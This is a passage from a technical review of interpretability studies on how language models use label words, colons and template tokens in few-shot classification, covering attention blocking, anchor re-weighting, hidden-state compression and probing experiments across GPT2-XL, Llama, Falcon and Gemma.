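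The longer blocks help with this problem. If isolating label words throughout the second half of the network did not change the answers, the label words would have to finish gathering useful information by the midpoint. But blocks that start at the output can only set an upper limit on how deep in the network this gathering continues, and blocks that start at the input mix the direct effect of the lowest layers with that of the layers above them.

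Blocking attention in a fixed number of layers at a time, at successive depths, would be more informative. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) does this to study how a model chooses among described options. It blocks one kind of connection at a time, for example from an option's marker to that option's description, in windows of four consecutive layers that advance two layers at a time. As controls, it blocks other kinds of connection in the same layers, so depth can't explain differences between their effects.

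Applying the design to few-shot classification would test the gathering claim. If the claim is right, isolation should do the most damage in the early windows and little around the middle of the network. Newer models might show the opposite, since Gao and Gao found that the class of a sentence reaches the label position in the middle layers.

*Stochastic Chameleons* blocks attention in individual middle and later layers, but at the prompt's last token and for a different task. In Llama-3, it blocks attention in layer 17, where information from the context first reaches the last token, and in layer 24, where most of it arrives. It compares these with two random lower layers and two random higher ones. A similar comparison would also improve the isolation experiment.

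### Why random words are a poor comparison

Isolating random non-label words does little harm, so the model is not so fragile that any interference with attention in early layers changes the answer. This result is much weaker evidence on whether label words are special.

One problem with the comparison is that random non-label tokens in AGNews are nearly always words from the articles, since the four demonstrations come to about 150 tokens. Isolating a few of these words leaves well over a hundred others intact, and the model can probably get the topic from those. Isolating the label words, however, affects every label in the prompt. SST-2 demonstrations are much shorter, so random choices fall on format tokens more often.

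The forerunner tokens, which are the colons right before the label words, would be a closer match. Each demonstration has one, and it comes after the whole text, so it could gather the same content. Line breaks between demonstrations are also worth testing. If isolating all the colons did as much damage as isolating all the label words, the experiment would show that the model gathers content at the ends of demonstrations, and that label words are only one of the places where it does so.

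Later work suggests that this comparison matters. *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* stops the test example from attending to certain kinds of token in the demonstrations, but always leaves the label words available. Llama 2 7B averaged 70.7% on six datasets with nothing blocked. It lost 3.8 points when the test example couldn't attend to content words, and 32.8 points when it couldn't attend to template tokens, the paper's name for format tokens. The paper concludes that claims about label words need more nuance.

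The size of the effect varies between models. Gemma 3 4B, which is newer than Llama 2, averaged 81.4% on three datasets without the template tokens and 85.6% without the content words. It evidently performs much better than Llama 2 with only the label words and the remaining text.

These experiments don't test whether label words gather information, because the label words can still attend to anything. But they do show that ordinary words are a weak baseline to compare label words against. Llama 2 performs almost as well without direct access to any of the content words in the demonstrations, so losing access to a few isolated ones was unlikely to matter much.

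### Losing the format while keeping the class

Wang and colleagues use one AGNews article, labeled "World", to show why they need word loyalty as well as label loyalty. The model predicts the label "World" whether or not label words are isolated in the first five layers, but its five most probable next words change. Without isolation, they are "World", "Technology", "Politics", "Israel" and "Human". With isolation, they are a line break, "The", "Google", the end-of-text token and "A".

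The predicted label is whichever of the four label words is most probable, so it can still be "World" after "World" has dropped out of the top five. For this article, label loyalty is perfect and word loyalty is zero. The altered model still ranks the right topic above the other three, but a topic name is no longer a likely next word.

An invented example shows the difference between the two kinds of damage. Suppose the intact model gives "World" a probability of 0.40 and the other three labels 0.20 in total. After isolation, it gives them 0.02 and 0.01. "World" is still twice as likely as the other labels together, so the model's preference among the classes hasn't changed. But the total probability of a label word has fallen from 0.60 to 0.03. That fall alone could cause a drop in word loyalty, and it would not show whether label words gather the content of articles.

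Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, are a possible explanation. These heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and copy it. At the final colon of an AGNews prompt, they would attend to the labels that followed earlier colons, such as "World" and "Sports". For this to work, the position of "World" must hold a record that the previous token was a colon, which it can only get by attending to that colon. Isolating the label words in the early layers would prevent this. The model would then lose information about what kind of word belongs after the final colon, even if the label positions never held anything about the articles.

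The format tokens seem to serve the same purpose. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, blocking attention to the template tokens reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy on AGNews from 85.0% to 0.9%. Guessing among the four topics would give 25%, so the model most likely stopped answering with topic names rather than confusing the topics.

One article doesn't show how common this is in the isolation experiment. One could find out by reporting, for every item, the total probability of the label words and each label's share of that total. Label loyalty is a rough measure of those shares, so of the two measures Wang and colleagues used, it is the one that bears on the gathering claim. However, it only detects a change when the most probable label changes.

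### Blocking separate links in Llama 3

The closest later test is in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, which blocks particular kinds of connection in Llama 3 8B and measures accuracy. With four demonstrations and nothing blocked, the model averages 68.55%. Accuracy is 17.90 points lower without demonstrations and would be 36.05 points lower with random guessing. The blocks start at the lowest layer and cover a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the network. The entries below are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

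| Blocked connection | First 25% of layers | First 50% | First 75% | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration text to its colon | −4.98 | −15.82 | −23.43 | −30.60 |
| Test text to the final colon | −13.87 | −21.10 | −24.74 | −28.38 |
| Demonstration colon to its label word | −2.24 | −3.45 | −3.39 | −3.42 |
| Label words to the final colon | −5.14 | −10.03 | −11.36 | −10.22 |

As a control for each entry, the study also blocked an equal number of randomly chosen connections in the same layers. This reduced scores by at most 3.3 points for the first row and about half a point or less for the others, so the main effects are well above those of the controls.

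Blocking attention from each colon to its label word reduces performance by only about 3.4 points. Blocking it in just the first quarter of the network produces two thirds of that drop, which fits the claim that label words gather information early. The drop is small, but the label words could still attend directly to the text, so fully isolating them in the same model might have a larger effect.

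Cutting the links from the text to the colons does far more harm than cutting the link from the colon to the label. The effect of depth also differs, with the loss growing from 5 points to nearly 16 when the block extends from a quarter to half of the network. In this model, the colons therefore depend on attention in layers that a test of only the first five would mostly miss. The comparison needs some care, because blocking text to colons removes many connections per demonstration, while blocking colon to label removes one.

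Care is also needed because cutting the colons off from the text in all layers leaves an accuracy of about 38%, well below the 51% that the model reaches with no demonstrations. If the block only removed the demonstrations' information, accuracy should fall no further than about 51%. The altered colons must therefore be pushing the model toward wrong answers, perhaps because they hold states that later layers never normally receive. The same may be true of isolated label words in GPT2-XL. A control for this would replace the near-zero update at each label position with an average update computed over many prompts.

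The last row concerns the reading claim. When the final colon can't attend to the label words in any layer, accuracy falls by 10.22 points. This is a substantial loss, but smaller than the loss from removing the demonstrations, so some of their benefit must reach the answer by another route. The study suggests several. For example, the colon in the fourth demonstration has already gone through the same process as the final colon, using the three demonstrations before it, so the final colon could copy from there. Blocking attention between colons lowered accuracy by 0.75 to 1.56 points, so this route seems to exist but to contribute little when the others are available.

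### Anchor re-weighting

Wang and colleagues' second intervention makes the target position attend more or less to each label word. They derive it by treating the attention module as a classifier. If the target's attention to label word *i* stands for the probability of class *i*, the earlier formula for comparing label keys also gives the log ratio of two classes' probabilities. It has nearly the same form as logistic regression, a standard method of classification. For class *i* and the last class, *C*, logistic regression uses

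$$\log\frac{\Pr(Y=i \mid x)}{\Pr(Y=C \mid x)} = \beta_0^i + \boldsymbol{\beta}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}$$

The target's query, divided by $\sqrt{d}$, corresponds to the input **x**, and the difference between two keys corresponds to the coefficients $\boldsymbol{\beta}_i$. Attention has no counterpart to the constant $\beta_0^i$, which makes a class more or less likely regardless of the input. Wang and colleagues add one. Adding a constant to a logarithm is the same as multiplying the original quantity, so the rule becomes

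$$\hat{A}(q,p_i) = \exp(\beta_0^i)\,A(q,p_i)$$

All other attention weights stay the same. If the target's attention weight on "Positive" is 0.20 and the learned constant is 0.5, the new weight is 0.20 × e^0.5 ≈ 0.33. The multiplication comes after the softmax and there is no rescaling, so the head's weights now sum to 1.13.

The analogy to logistic regression is loose. Logistic regression learns its coefficients from data, but here the keys come from the demonstrations and only the constants are trained. The answer also depends on the values the heads copy, summed over all layers, and on what the target position takes from the rest of the prompt, so a head's attention weights aren't class probabilities.

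The method learns a separate constant for every label word, head and layer. GPT2-XL has 1,200 heads in total, so there are 2,400 constants for SST-2, 4,800 each for AGNews and EmoC, and 7,200 for TREC. Training uses four extra examples per class, which gives 300 parameters per training example on every dataset. Wang and colleagues trained the constants for ten passes, one example at a time, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.01. Adam's updates are usually no larger than the learning rate, so over the 80 updates for SST-2, a constant that starts at zero could move by about 0.8, enough to roughly double or halve an attention weight.

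They compared the result with two ordinary prompts, one with the same single demonstration per class and one with five per class. The second prompt used the same labelled examples in total, except on AGNews, where only three per class fitted.

| Method | SST-2 | TREC | AGNews | EmoC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration per class | 61.28 | 57.56 | 73.32 | 15.44 | 51.90 |
| Five demonstrations per class | 64.75 | 60.40 | 52.52 | 9.80 | 46.87 |
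| One per class, with re-weighting | 90.07 | 60.92 | 81.94 | 41.64 | 68.64 |

The average rises by 16.7 points. More than four fifths of the total gain comes from SST-2 and EmoC, the two datasets on which the unmodified model was close to or below chance. On TREC, re-weighting is only half a point better than adding the examples to the prompt.

### What a trained multiplier can show

Re-weighting works well here as a way to improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues also say it confirms the crucial role of anchors, but the evidence for that is weak. Training can improve a model by adjusting many parts of it. Wang and colleagues describe their method as a kind of adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to a fixed model, and adapters don't have to be at label words to work. Neither of their baselines is trained, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of training from the benefit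 of choosing label words.

The large gain on SST-2 could come from correcting a constant preference for "Positive". Suppose the log-probability of "Positive" minus that of "Negative" is 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 on three negative reviews, and 2.0, 2.4 and 3.0 on three positive reviews. The model answers "Positive" every time and scores 50%. Subtracting 1.5 from each difference raises the score to 100%, because the difference was already larger for every positive review than for any negative one.

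Re-weighting can supply such a correction even if label words have gathered no information. The value at "Negative" contains the word's own identity, so more attention to that position makes the answer "Negative" more likely, whatever else the position holds. The improvement therefore doesn't support the claim that label words gather information. It does suggest that the target position draws on the label words, though it may draw on other positions too.

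Several fairly simple experiments would strengthen the evidence. One could train the same number of constants on the same examples, but use them to re-weight the target's attention to the colons or to random words in the demonstrations. A baseline with one trained constant per class, added directly to the output, would show how much of the gain comes from correcting a preference for one label. To test the reading claim, one could train the constants only in the first half of the network or only in the second half. If the claim is right, the second half should account for most of the improvement.

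Gao and Gao ran a similar experiment on attention heads in Qwen3-4B. They identified twenty heads in the later layers that attend from the prompt's final arrow, which has the same role as the final colon, to the label words of sentences in the same class as the new one. They then doubled the attention output of three of these heads at the arrow, on prompts they hadn't used to choose the heads. The margin rose by 0.40 nats when the labels were rare words and by 0.25 nats when they were arbitrary symbols. Doubling three random heads raised it by 0.04 and 0.03 nats, respectively.

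The experiment involved no training, so the improvement can't come from fitting thousands of parameters to a few examples. The results for random heads show that amplification doesn't help at every head. Too much amplification also hurt, as multiplying the three heads' output by eight lowered the margin by 0.56 and 0.84 nats. The experiment supports the view that particular heads in newer models read from label words. But it amplifies everything those heads bring to the final position, so it doesn't compare label words with other places they might read from.

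## Keeping only some positions of the demonstrations

In the isolation experiments, Wang and colleagues prevented label words from gathering content and measured how much this disrupted the model's predictions. They also ran the opposite test, keeping the hidden states at only a few positions in the demonstrations, discarding the rest, and checking whether the model could still classify new texts. They present this as a way to make the model faster, but it also tests whether the kept positions hold what the model needs. If they do, the model should answer much as before.

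### How the test works

The model first processes the demonstrations in full. At every layer, the experimenter saves the hidden states at chosen positions, such as "Positive" and "Negative", and discards the rest. For each new review, the model processes only the review and its format tokens. At each layer, it puts the saved states before those of the new tokens, which can then attend to the saved states as if they were still part of the prompt.

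The causal mask makes this possible, because it keeps the demonstrations' hidden states the same for every new review.

The saved state at "Positive" still holds whatever information it took from "A warm, funny film with a superb cast" before the experimenter discarded those words. The target position can no longer attend to those words, so any information it gets about the first review must come from a saved state. The saved states come from all layers, so the test can't show where in the network information from the reviews reached the label words.

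### Wang and colleagues' compression experiment

When Wang and colleagues saved only the states at the label words in preliminary experiments, the model favoured common words such as "the" over the label words, which suggests that it no longer had information about what type of answer to give. They therefore saved the states at the format tokens too, and all their published compression results are for this combination.

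They compared it with two alternatives that are equally fast. One puts the format tokens and label words in front of the new review as ordinary text, without the demonstration reviews:

```
Review: Sentiment: Positive
Review: Sentiment: Negative
```

The other keeps the format states but replaces the label states with the same number of states from random non-label words. Wang and colleagues also drew 20 sets of random words and reported the set with the highest label loyalty. The table gives averages over the four datasets. The last column shows the share of the intact model's above-chance accuracy that remains.

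| Model | Available from the demonstrations | Accuracy | Label loyalty | Word loyalty | Above-chance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | Everything | 51.90 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| | Format and label states | 45.04 | 79.47 | 62.17 | 70% |
| | Format and label text | 38.77 | 51.05 | 36.65 | 42% |
| | Format and random-word states | 39.96 | 48.96 | 5.59 | 47% |
| | The same, best of 20 sets | 41.72 | 57.52 | 4.49 | 55% |
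| GPT-J | Everything | 56.82 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| | Format and label states | 55.59 | 89.06 | 75.04 | 96% |
| | Format and label text | 40.83 | 53.45 | 43.85 | 42% |
| | Format and random-word states | 31.51 | 49.03 | 2.16 | 8% |
| | The same, best of 20 sets | 52.34 | 71.10 | 11.36 | 84% |

Uniform guessing would give an average accuracy of 29.2%. GPT2-XL scores 22.7 points above that when intact and 15.9 points above it when compressed, so compression preserves 70% of the above-chance accuracy. This percentage is rough because GPT2-XL scores well below chance on EmoC, so a change that only made its answers there more random would raise the average.

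Compression works much better in GPT-J, where accuracy falls by 1.23 points, than in GPT2-XL, where it falls by 6.86. (The paper's text gives the GPT-J drop as 1.5 points, which doesn't match its table.) With compression, GPT2-XL gives a different answer than it does with the full prompt on about a fifth of the items. Processing is between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as with the full prompt, with the largest gains on AGNews, which has the longest demonstrations.

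### What the saved states add to the words

The comparison with bare text is the most informative part of the experiment. Both conditions provide the same format tokens and label words, but the model computed the saved states with the demonstration reviews present. Full demonstrations beat bare text by 13.1 points in GPT2-XL, and the saved states recover 6.3 of those points. In GPT-J, they recover 14.8 of 16.0 points. The saved states therefore hold something useful that the words alone don't provide.

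Part of the gap may arise because the bare text is odd, since its reviews are empty. A fairer baseline would compute the states with unrelated text in place of each review.

The bigger problem is that the comparison changes the label states and the format states together. The format tokens include the colon just before each label word. Suppose this colon holds the review's sentiment and the state at "Positive" holds nothing except the word's own identity. We would then expect every result in the table:

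- Format and label states together work, because the colon supplies the sentiment and the label word supplies the name that goes with it.
- Bare text does worse, because the colons have no reviews to attend to.
- Random words do worse, because the label names are missing.

If colons did all the gathering, label states alone would also be expected to fail, since they would carry no sentiment. The experiment is thus compatible with the claim that label words gather the content, but it can't rule out this alternative. A further test could combine format states from the full demonstrations with label states from the bare text, and then do the reverse. If label words gather the content, the second combination should work better.

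### What the random-word baseline shows

Wang and colleagues included random words to illustrate that the label states hold most of the demonstration information. But replacing a label state also removes the label's name. Word loyalty was only 5.59% in GPT2-XL and 2.16% in GPT-J, so the models' most likely next words changed almost completely.

*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) found that six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters treat the words in the label positions as a complete list of possible answers. When the labels were varied nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models gave those words 42% to 67% of the probability. Keeping only the label states would therefore work better than keeping only random-word states, even if the label states contained no information from the reviews.

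The result for GPT-J's best random set is harder to reconcile with the idea that predictions rely primarily on label words. Its accuracy is 52.34%, only 3.25 points lower than with label states, although the new review can't attend to any label position in the demonstrations. Picking the best of 20 sets inflates this baseline's accuracy, and its label loyalty is 18 points lower than with label states. Still, format states and a few well-chosen words can provide most of GPT-J's above-chance accuracy.

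### Why label states alone might fail

Wang and colleagues suggest that the format tokens help the model determine which answers are possible. The format tokens may also matter because they include the first token of the prompt, which in this paper is a word such as "Review". Keeping only the label states discards that token.

Many attention heads put their weight on the first position when no other position is useful, and researchers call such a position an attention sink. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao replaced the value at the first position with zero in every layer. This lowered the margin by 0.43 nats on prompts with repeated labels and by 0.76 nats on prompts where every label was different. Yet that position held only the first word of the prompt, which had no special importance to the task.

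If GPT2-XL uses its first position in a similar way, removing it would disturb heads throughout the network, whatever the label words contain. Adding back only the first token's state would test this. If the label states then worked, their earlier failure would be little evidence about the other format tokens.

### Hiding tokens and deleting them

*Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models* applies the same idea to more models and more kinds of token. It divides the demonstrations, apart from the label words, into three groups:

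- **Template tokens** are the format tokens, such as "Article:" and "Answer:", and the line breaks.
- **Stopwords** are punctuation marks and common words such as "the" and "of". The line break belongs to this group too.
- **Content tokens** are the remaining words of the demonstration texts.

The researchers either hid a group from the test example, as in the blocking results described earlier, or deleted it. The colons and label words could still gather information from hidden content tokens. The researchers deleted content tokens by removing them from the prompt before the model ran, so no other position could gather information from them.

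They call a group performance-critical if it passes both a sufficiency test and a necessity test. Let $H_P$ be the hidden states of the whole prompt before the test example, and $H^*$ those of the group. The conditions are

$$\mathrm{Acc}(H^*) \gg \mathrm{Acc}(\emptyset) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Acc}(H_P) \gg \mathrm{Acc}(H_P - H^*)$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(H)$ is the accuracy when the test example can attend only to the states in $H$. In words, keeping the group should help a lot and hiding it should hurt a lot.

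The main experiments used OpenLlama 3B and Llama models with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters, with further tests on Llama 2, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The six classification datasets were AGNews, SST-2, TREC, DBPedia, which has 14 topic classes, and RTE and CB, which are about whether one sentence follows from another. Each prompt had four randomly chosen demonstrations, and each test used up to 500 items.

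The prompts also began with an instruction that named all the classes. The researchers never hid this instruction, so the model could still get the class names from it when it couldn't attend to the label words in the demonstrations. Wang and colleagues' prompts had no such instruction.

### Label words against the rest of the template

The main tests always left the label words visible, because the researchers relied on Wang and colleagues' finding that these words are important. An appendix repeats some tests with the label words hidden. The table gives average accuracy over the six datasets for both sets of tests. "Opening words" are words such as "Article" that introduce each demonstration's text. For the row with opening words, the researchers hid the colons and words such as "Answer", but may have left the line breaks visible.

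| Visible in the demonstrations | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 19.5 | 25.6 | 19.0 | 54.6 |
| Template tokens | 24.5 | 40.6 | 43.1 | 47.8 |
| Labels and content tokens | 34.3 | 41.2 | 38.0 | 47.9 |
| Labels and opening words | 53.0 | 59.7 | 54.4 | 72.0 |
| Labels and template tokens | 56.9 | 70.9 | 70.7 | 79.2 |
| Everything | 58.0 | 74.8 | 70.4 | 81.6 |

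Keeping only the labels and template tokens works almost as well as keeping the full prompt in all four models. This agrees with the GPT-J compression result and extends it to more datasets and larger models.

Accuracy is much lower when either group is kept without the other. Hiding the labels while keeping the template lowers it by 28 to 32 points. In every model, keeping the labels and only the opening words gives accuracy 11 to 29 points higher than keeping the full template without labels. This is the best evidence here that label words specifically matter, because an opening word can't hold information about the text that follows it, although it can hold information about earlier demonstrations.

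Some of the loss from hiding labels comes from disrupting the format. On SST-2, Llama 33B scores 17.3% when the labels are hidden and the rest of the template is visible, but 88.9% when the colons are hidden too. Since 17.3% is far below chance on a two-way task, the model probably stopped answering with "Positive" or "Negative". Seeing a colon with no label after it may lead the model to continue with something else.

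With the colons hidden in both conditions, hiding the labels lowers accuracy by 15 to 27 points instead of 28 to 32. The effect is still substantial, but it includes the loss of the label names and varies greatly between tasks. In Llama 33B, with the colons visible, hiding the labels lowers accuracy from 80.5% to 77.3% on AGNews and from 75.2% to 31.0% on DBPedia. The instruction names all 14 DBPedia classes, but this evidently doesn't replace the label words in the demonstrations.

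### How much of the template effect comes from line breaks

Labels and content tokens do poorly together, so label words seem to need some help from the template. Much of this help may come from the line breaks. When the researchers measured the cost of hiding the template, they also hid the line breaks. In an appendix they left the line breaks visible, and the cost became much smaller:

| Model | Template and line breaks hidden | Template hidden, line breaks visible |
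|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | −23.8 | −5.4 |
| Llama 7B | −37.6 | −12.8 |
| Llama 13B | −31.5 | −17.9 |
| Llama 33B | −32.7 | −9.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | −32.8 | −7.7 |
| Mistral 7B | −22.8 | −3.8 |

The caption of the appendix table contradicts its text and describes the line breaks as hidden. The higher accuracies fit the text better.

So the large drop for Llama 2 7B, which seemed to show that words such as "Answer" are essential, mostly disappears when line breaks are available. Line breaks could help by marking where a text ends and its label begins. They could also store content, because a line break after a label can attend to the demonstration's text and label. Some later methods for compressing long prompts, such as SepLLM, keep the states at separators for this reason.

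The line breaks can't fully replace the labels, though. They are part of the template, and keeping the template alone works much worse than keeping it with the labels.

A separate experiment replaced the template words with random strings. Using the same strings in every demonstration lowered Llama 13B's average accuracy from 70.4% to 49.3%, and using different strings each time lowered it to 24.3%. Any of these strings could in principle store the content of the preceding text, so the further drop when they don't repeat suggests that the model also needs to recognise the final prompt as another instance of the same pattern.

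### Evidence that content reaches the remaining positions

The comparison between hiding and deleting content tokens is a larger version of Wang and colleagues' comparison between saved states and bare text. In both conditions, the test example can attend to the label words, template tokens and stopwords, but not to content tokens. The tokens it can attend to could gather information from the content only when the content tokens were hidden rather than deleted.

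| Model | Content hidden | Content deleted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 57.1 | 44.3 | 12.8 |
| Llama 7B | 72.8 | 54.9 | 17.9 |
| Llama 13B | 70.6 | 65.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama 33B | 80.1 | 70.4 | 9.7 |

Accuracy is higher in every model when the other positions could gather information from the content. Deleting the content also leaves a strange string of commas and words like "the", which may account for part of the difference. The results still support the general idea that models collect content at a few positions and use it there.

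These results don't show which positions hold the content, because the labels, colons, line breaks and stopwords all remain visible. They are evidence that the content is gathered somewhere in the template or at stopwords, but not that it is gathered at label words in particular. One could settle this by hiding the content and then hiding either the labels or the colons, while supplying the missing label names in some other way.

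Template tokens help more than content tokens or stopwords even when the number of tokens is equal, so their advantage doesn't come from being more numerous. With the Llama tokenizer, the prompts contain on average 221 content tokens, 45 stopwords and 53 template tokens. When Mistral 7B could attend to the labels and just ten other tokens, it averaged 58.0% with content tokens, 70.8% with stopwords and 76.3% with template tokens. Ten tokens drawn from all groups gave 67.6%.

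Stopwords seem useful but replaceable. The models may store some content at stopwords when they are present, but deleting them from the text changed average accuracy by less than a point in all four main models.

Template tokens also matter in tasks without label words, such as translation, where the answer is a whole sentence and no single word could serve as an anchor. In English-to-French translation, the researchers always left the translations in the demonstrations visible. Llama 7B scored 11.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, when it could also attend to content tokens, and 35.5 when it could attend to template tokens instead.

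### Gemma 3 and other newer models

The newest model tested is Gemma 3 4B, from 2025, which was run on AGNews, SST-2 and DBPedia. With the label words and only one other kind of token visible, its accuracy averaged 18.0% with content tokens, 80.4% with stopwords and 85.6% with template tokens. The 81.4% mentioned earlier, with only the template hidden, therefore depends on the stopwords rather than on ordinary text in general.

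The paper also gives no accuracy for Gemma without demonstrations or with the full prompt, so it is unclear how much the demonstrations helped. On all three datasets, its figures for Gemma with template tokens alone match those with template tokens and stopwords to two decimal places. Either the stopwords made no difference, or one set of figures was copied from the other.

Gao and Gao also cover newer models, but they mostly exchange activations between prompts or disable heads instead of keeping a few positions and discarding the rest. The simplest version of the compression test is still missing for recent models. It would keep the states at the label words and the first token, and nothing else from the demonstrations.

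## What can be decoded from label words and the colons before them

Researchers block attention or discard positions to test what a model can do without, and they decode a position's hidden states to find out what information it holds. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho et al.) uses decoding on Llama 3 (8B and 70B) and Falcon (7B and 40B), with six datasets that include SST-2, TREC and AGNews. The experiments test 512 texts per dataset, and each prompt has four demonstrations unless stated otherwise.

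They describe in-context classification as three steps:

1. **Encoding.** The model encodes each text at the forerunner token, the colon just before the label.
2. **Merging.** Attention heads copy this encoding from the colon into the label word, where it joins the label's own identity.
3. **Retrieval.** At the final colon, other heads find label words whose merged text resembles the new text, and copy their labels.

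In this account, as in Wang and colleagues', the answer comes from the label words. The difference is that the colon first collects the content of the text, and the label word then receives it from the colon.

### Comparing hidden states with a sentence encoder

To measure how well a position represents a text, Cho and colleagues compare it with BGE M3, a separate model that turns whole sentences into vectors. Their measure, kernel alignment, checks whether the two models agree on which texts are similar. For text *i*, let $N_1(i)$ be its *K* nearest neighbours according to the language model's hidden states, and $N_2(i)$ its *K* nearest neighbours according to BGE M3. The score is

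$$\mathrm{KA}_i = \frac{|N_1(i) \cap N_2(i)|}{K}$$

averaged over all texts. Suppose *K* is 3, and BGE M3 puts reviews 4, 7 and 9 closest to "A warm, funny film with a superb cast". If the states at the colon put reviews 4, 9 and 12 closest, the score is 2/3. The study uses 64 neighbours among 512 texts, so unrelated vectors would score about 64/512, or 0.125.

In Llama 3 70B, alignment at the colon rises over layers 0 to 28 of 80 and then stays high. Alignment at the label word is lower. Cho and colleagues present this as a correction to Wang and colleagues. They say the label word's state encodes the text poorly, and the colon's state encodes it best of the positions they compared.

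The label word does worse even though it starts with an advantage. Before the first layer runs, every "positive" has the same embedding, so the nearest neighbours of a positive review are other positive reviews. If BGE M3 also separates the classes completely, and each of two classes has 256 texts, the expected overlap is 64/256, or 0.25. This is twice the random value, before the label position has received any information from the reviews.

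When the labels are correct, a label position that gathered only the class of the review would gain nothing beyond the label's name. Its neighbours would still be arbitrary reviews of the same class, and the score would stay at 0.25. Kernel alignment therefore can't distinguish a label word that has gathered the class from one that has gathered nothing. The low scores are evidence against label words holding a full encoding of the text, but not against their holding the class, which is all that classification needs.

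The encoding at the colon also depends on what comes before it. Alignment improves with more demonstrations. Without demonstrations, alignment is worse for texts whose words the model predicts poorly, but this relationship disappears with eight demonstrations.

### The colon as a position and as a character

The colon could be a good place to encode the text because it is a colon, or because it comes right before the label. Cho and colleagues changed the SST-2 template, which reads "sentence: … sentiment: …", and measured accuracy:

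| Template | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 91.60% |
| Colons replaced with "@" | 91.41% |
| Colons replaced with "hello" | 78.91% |
| Colons replaced with "positive" | 71.48% |
| Colons deleted | 85.74% |
| Line breaks deleted | 93.36% |
| "sentence:" and "sentiment:" deleted | 79.10% |
| All of these deleted | 50.98% |

An "@" works as well as a colon, so the character isn't essential. Deleting the colons lowers accuracy by only about six points, perhaps because "sentiment" then comes right before the label and can take over the colon's role. With no template, accuracy falls to chance. The model then has no regular sign of where a review ends and a label should follow, so this drop may have little to do with where it stores the review.

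### Classifying by the nearest average

The other method is a centroid classifier, a simple probe. Cho and colleagues take the hidden states for 256 labelled texts at one layer and average them within each class. They assign a new text to the class whose average is nearest to its hidden state. If the averages are (2, 1) for positive reviews and (0, 1) for negative ones, a new text with hidden state (1.5, 3) is about 2.1 from the first and 2.5 from the second, so the text is classified as positive.

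Accuracy at the colon is high and rises over roughly the same layers as kernel alignment. The class information is therefore present at the colon in a form that a linear boundary can separate. This test doesn't compare colons with label words, because a label word already names the correct answer.

Another reason to be cautious about the colon is that the model predicts the label there, so the probe may be detecting the model's upcoming answer rather than a stored encoding of the review. The two are hard to separate when the answer and the class are the same.

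The colon's state also reflects its place in the prompt. When Cho and colleagues put the same text after different numbers of demonstrations, its states were more alike at nearby positions than at distant ones. The states of different texts were also more alike when the texts were close together. They suggest that demonstrations near the end of a prompt have more influence because their position makes their states more similar to the new text's.

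### From the colon to the label word

Cho and colleagues track the merging step by comparing the colon's state in each layer with the label word's state in the next. They use "A", "B" and "C" as labels to reduce the initial advantage of meaningful labels. Alignment between the two positions grows slowly and then jumps once the encoding at the colon has stopped improving.

A test with deliberately wrong labels is more informative. On SST-2 and MR, another set of film reviews, Cho and colleagues train the centroid classifier on colons and apply it to label words. It recovers the text's class with high accuracy even when the label word names the opposite class, so its accuracy can't come from the label's name. This supports the gathering claim insofar as it shows that label positions contain the class of the preceding text, at least in the layers where the copying takes place.

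The timing fits that claim only loosely. The classifier's accuracy at label words declines after layer 35 of 80, so the copying occurs in the first half of the network, which is shallow by the definition in Wang and colleagues' footnote. But the jump comes only after about layer 28, far beyond the first five layers, which they blocked in their main experiment.

Cho and colleagues also look for the heads that do the copying. They count a head as a forerunner token head if the label word's attention to the colon is at least five times what an even spread would give. With 100 tokens before the label, the threshold is an attention weight of 0.05. The number of such heads peaks in the layers where the copying appears, and it is nearly the same for right and wrong labels, so the copying evidently doesn't depend on whether the label suits the text.

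They don't single out labels either. For the token at position *i*, with *n* tokens before it, the study computes

$$n \cdot a_{i,\,i-1}$$

which is its attention to the previous token relative to an even spread. In all four models, the values on SST-2 show no significant difference between label words and other tokens. Copying from the previous token seems to be a general habit that models acquire in pre-training.

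If so, the label word receives the review's encoding because it comes after the colon, and another word in its place would receive it too. The label word is useful because it adds the name of the class and because later heads attend to it. However, this evidence comes only from attention weights.

### Finding the matching label words

For the retrieval step, Cho and colleagues count the heads through which the final colon attends strongly to label words, which they call induction heads. More than half fail their test for attending to the correct labels, those that match the new text's class. They conclude that most induction heads copy labels almost at random, which biases the answer towards the most frequent label in the prompt.

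They also measure the share of attention on label words that goes to the correct ones. If the correct labels receive 0.3 and the others 0.1, the share is 0.75. This share is low when averaged over all heads in a layer, but considerable for the best head. They infer that the hidden states contain much information irrelevant to the task, and that only some heads compare texts along the relevant directions.

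The figure for the best head is inflated, though, because the study chooses that head separately for each test item, using the correct answer. With 64 heads in each layer of Llama 3 70B, one will often favour the right labels by chance. Choosing heads on some prompts and testing them on others, as Gao and Gao do, avoids this problem. Stronger evidence is that the heads that pass the test for correct labels overlap substantially between datasets, which chance alone wouldn't produce.

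Layer 31 of 80 has the most heads that pass. The earlier ablations in Llama 3 8B also suggest early extraction. Blocking attention from the final colon to label words in only the first half of the network hurt performance almost as much as blocking it in every layer. Wang and colleagues placed extraction in the deep half of GPT2-XL, but much of it seems to happen earlier in these newer models.

### Disabling each step

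The ablations of Llama 3 8B described earlier disable each step by blocking the attention connections it needs. Cho and colleagues repeat these ablations in Falcon 7B. The table gives the percentage accuracy when a connection is blocked in all layers.

| Condition | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 68.55 | 65.27 |
| Encoding: demonstration text to its colon | 37.95 | 36.17 |
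| Merging: demonstration colon to its label word | 65.13 | 64.00 |
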